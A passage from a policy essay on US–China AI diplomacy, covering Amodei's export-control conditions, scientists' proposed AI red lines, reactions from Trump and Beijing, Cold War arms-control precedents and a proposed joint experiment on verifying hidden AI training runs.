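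Amodei's conditions on China were to keep the restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, fight smuggling and stop unauthorised copying, and he urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back, which gave critics an easy objection. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomed the incident channel with China and repeated that Washington should pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

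Scientists from the two countries had already agreed on stricter language. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, have included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and, from China, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, two months before the governments met in Geneva, the participants proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to support research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that others could check.

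In these statements, Chinese and Western specialists wrote down limits on what AI systems may do, which their governments have never done together. Although the statements don't commit any government and the participants were already worried about AI, they weaken the explanation that the two countries see the dangers too differently to put anything in writing.

### What Washington and Beijing replied

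Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). By November he had softened a little, telling Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as quoted in Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). KJZZ linked the change to a series of technology outages that had led to the White House's cyber director losing his job. At a White House press conference, Trump also promised to keep pushing for more American data centres, so he seems willing to accept safety rules but not a limit on scale.

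Beijing's foreign ministry also attacked the essay. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. An editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, said the real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

These replies do not rule out a joint slowdown. Trump objected that China might pull ahead if the US slowed down, but that objection would be weaker if China verifiably slowed too. The Chinese criticism mostly concerned the controls on China that came with the proposal. Beijing has not said publicly how it would respond to an offer to slow down together without new restrictions. It would probably still hesitate, because a shared limit on progress would tend to preserve the American lead.

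Some people who want cooperation worry that bigger demands could make it harder to achieve. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the freelance policy adviser Falcucci thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". He accepted that the export controls might be sound, but thought that putting them first in a proposed partnership would reduce political room for manoeuvre. He recommended starting from what both sides stand to lose.

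There was one test of this worry in September, when the two governments announced the incident channel in nearly identical words less than two weeks after Amodei's essay and the angry replies. His wider proposal didn't prevent the narrow agreement, but it came from a company rather than the US government. If Bessent had made limits on training a condition of the channel, Beijing might well have refused both. American officials could avoid that risk by discussing pace separately and letting the channel go ahead whatever the outcome.

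### Whether small agreements grow

Small agreements between Washington and Moscow sometimes preceded larger ones. Less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement of June 1963, the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The hotline agreement may not have helped bring about the treaty, because fear after the Cuban missile crisis motivated both. The treaty still permitted underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Moscow would allow no more than three.

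Better monitoring equipment later allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on more. Talks on freezing the number of strategic missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without entering the country.

Limiting underground tests took longer. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to a limit of 150 kilotons on each test, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990 because Washington doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country brought their instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. By 1990 the two governments had agreed on new verification rules. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites the experiment as a model for AI.

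Other small agreements have remained limited in scope. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea lasted for decades but never led to a limit on either navy. The US–China maritime consultations begun in 1998 took 16 years to produce rules of behaviour for ships, and the two countries' 2015 cyber agreement weakened over time. No understanding between Washington and Beijing has yet led to a limit on what either may build.

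In the US–Soviet cases that did grow, the two sides had found a way of checking that neither thought too dangerous, and they had a reason to want more. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Washington and Beijing could find a similar motive in keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists, as Bessent wants to do, but that aim fits awkwardly with China's support for open-weight models.

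A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research group, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect negotiations (NIPP 2026). If Beijing failed to report a serious AI incident, officials who had spent a year building the AI Dialogue might prefer not to accuse it publicly. Washington accused China of breaking the 2015 promise only after the talks attached to it had lapsed.

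The greatest difference from the Cold War may be the time available. Anthropic, as quoted by CFR, said that earlier verification systems "took decades to build" and added, "We don't have that long." This is an argument for starting technical work on verification before any agreement on limits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to draft guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify them.

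The agenda of the AI Dialogue does not appear to include an AI version of the 1988 experiment, though one could be modest. Specialists from both countries could rent a few hundred ordinary chips in a third country such as Singapore. One team would declare a training job and hide a second one among the chips, and the other team would try to find the hidden job from power readings and network traffic. The teams would not need to bring valuable models, and taking part would not commit either government to slowing AI development.
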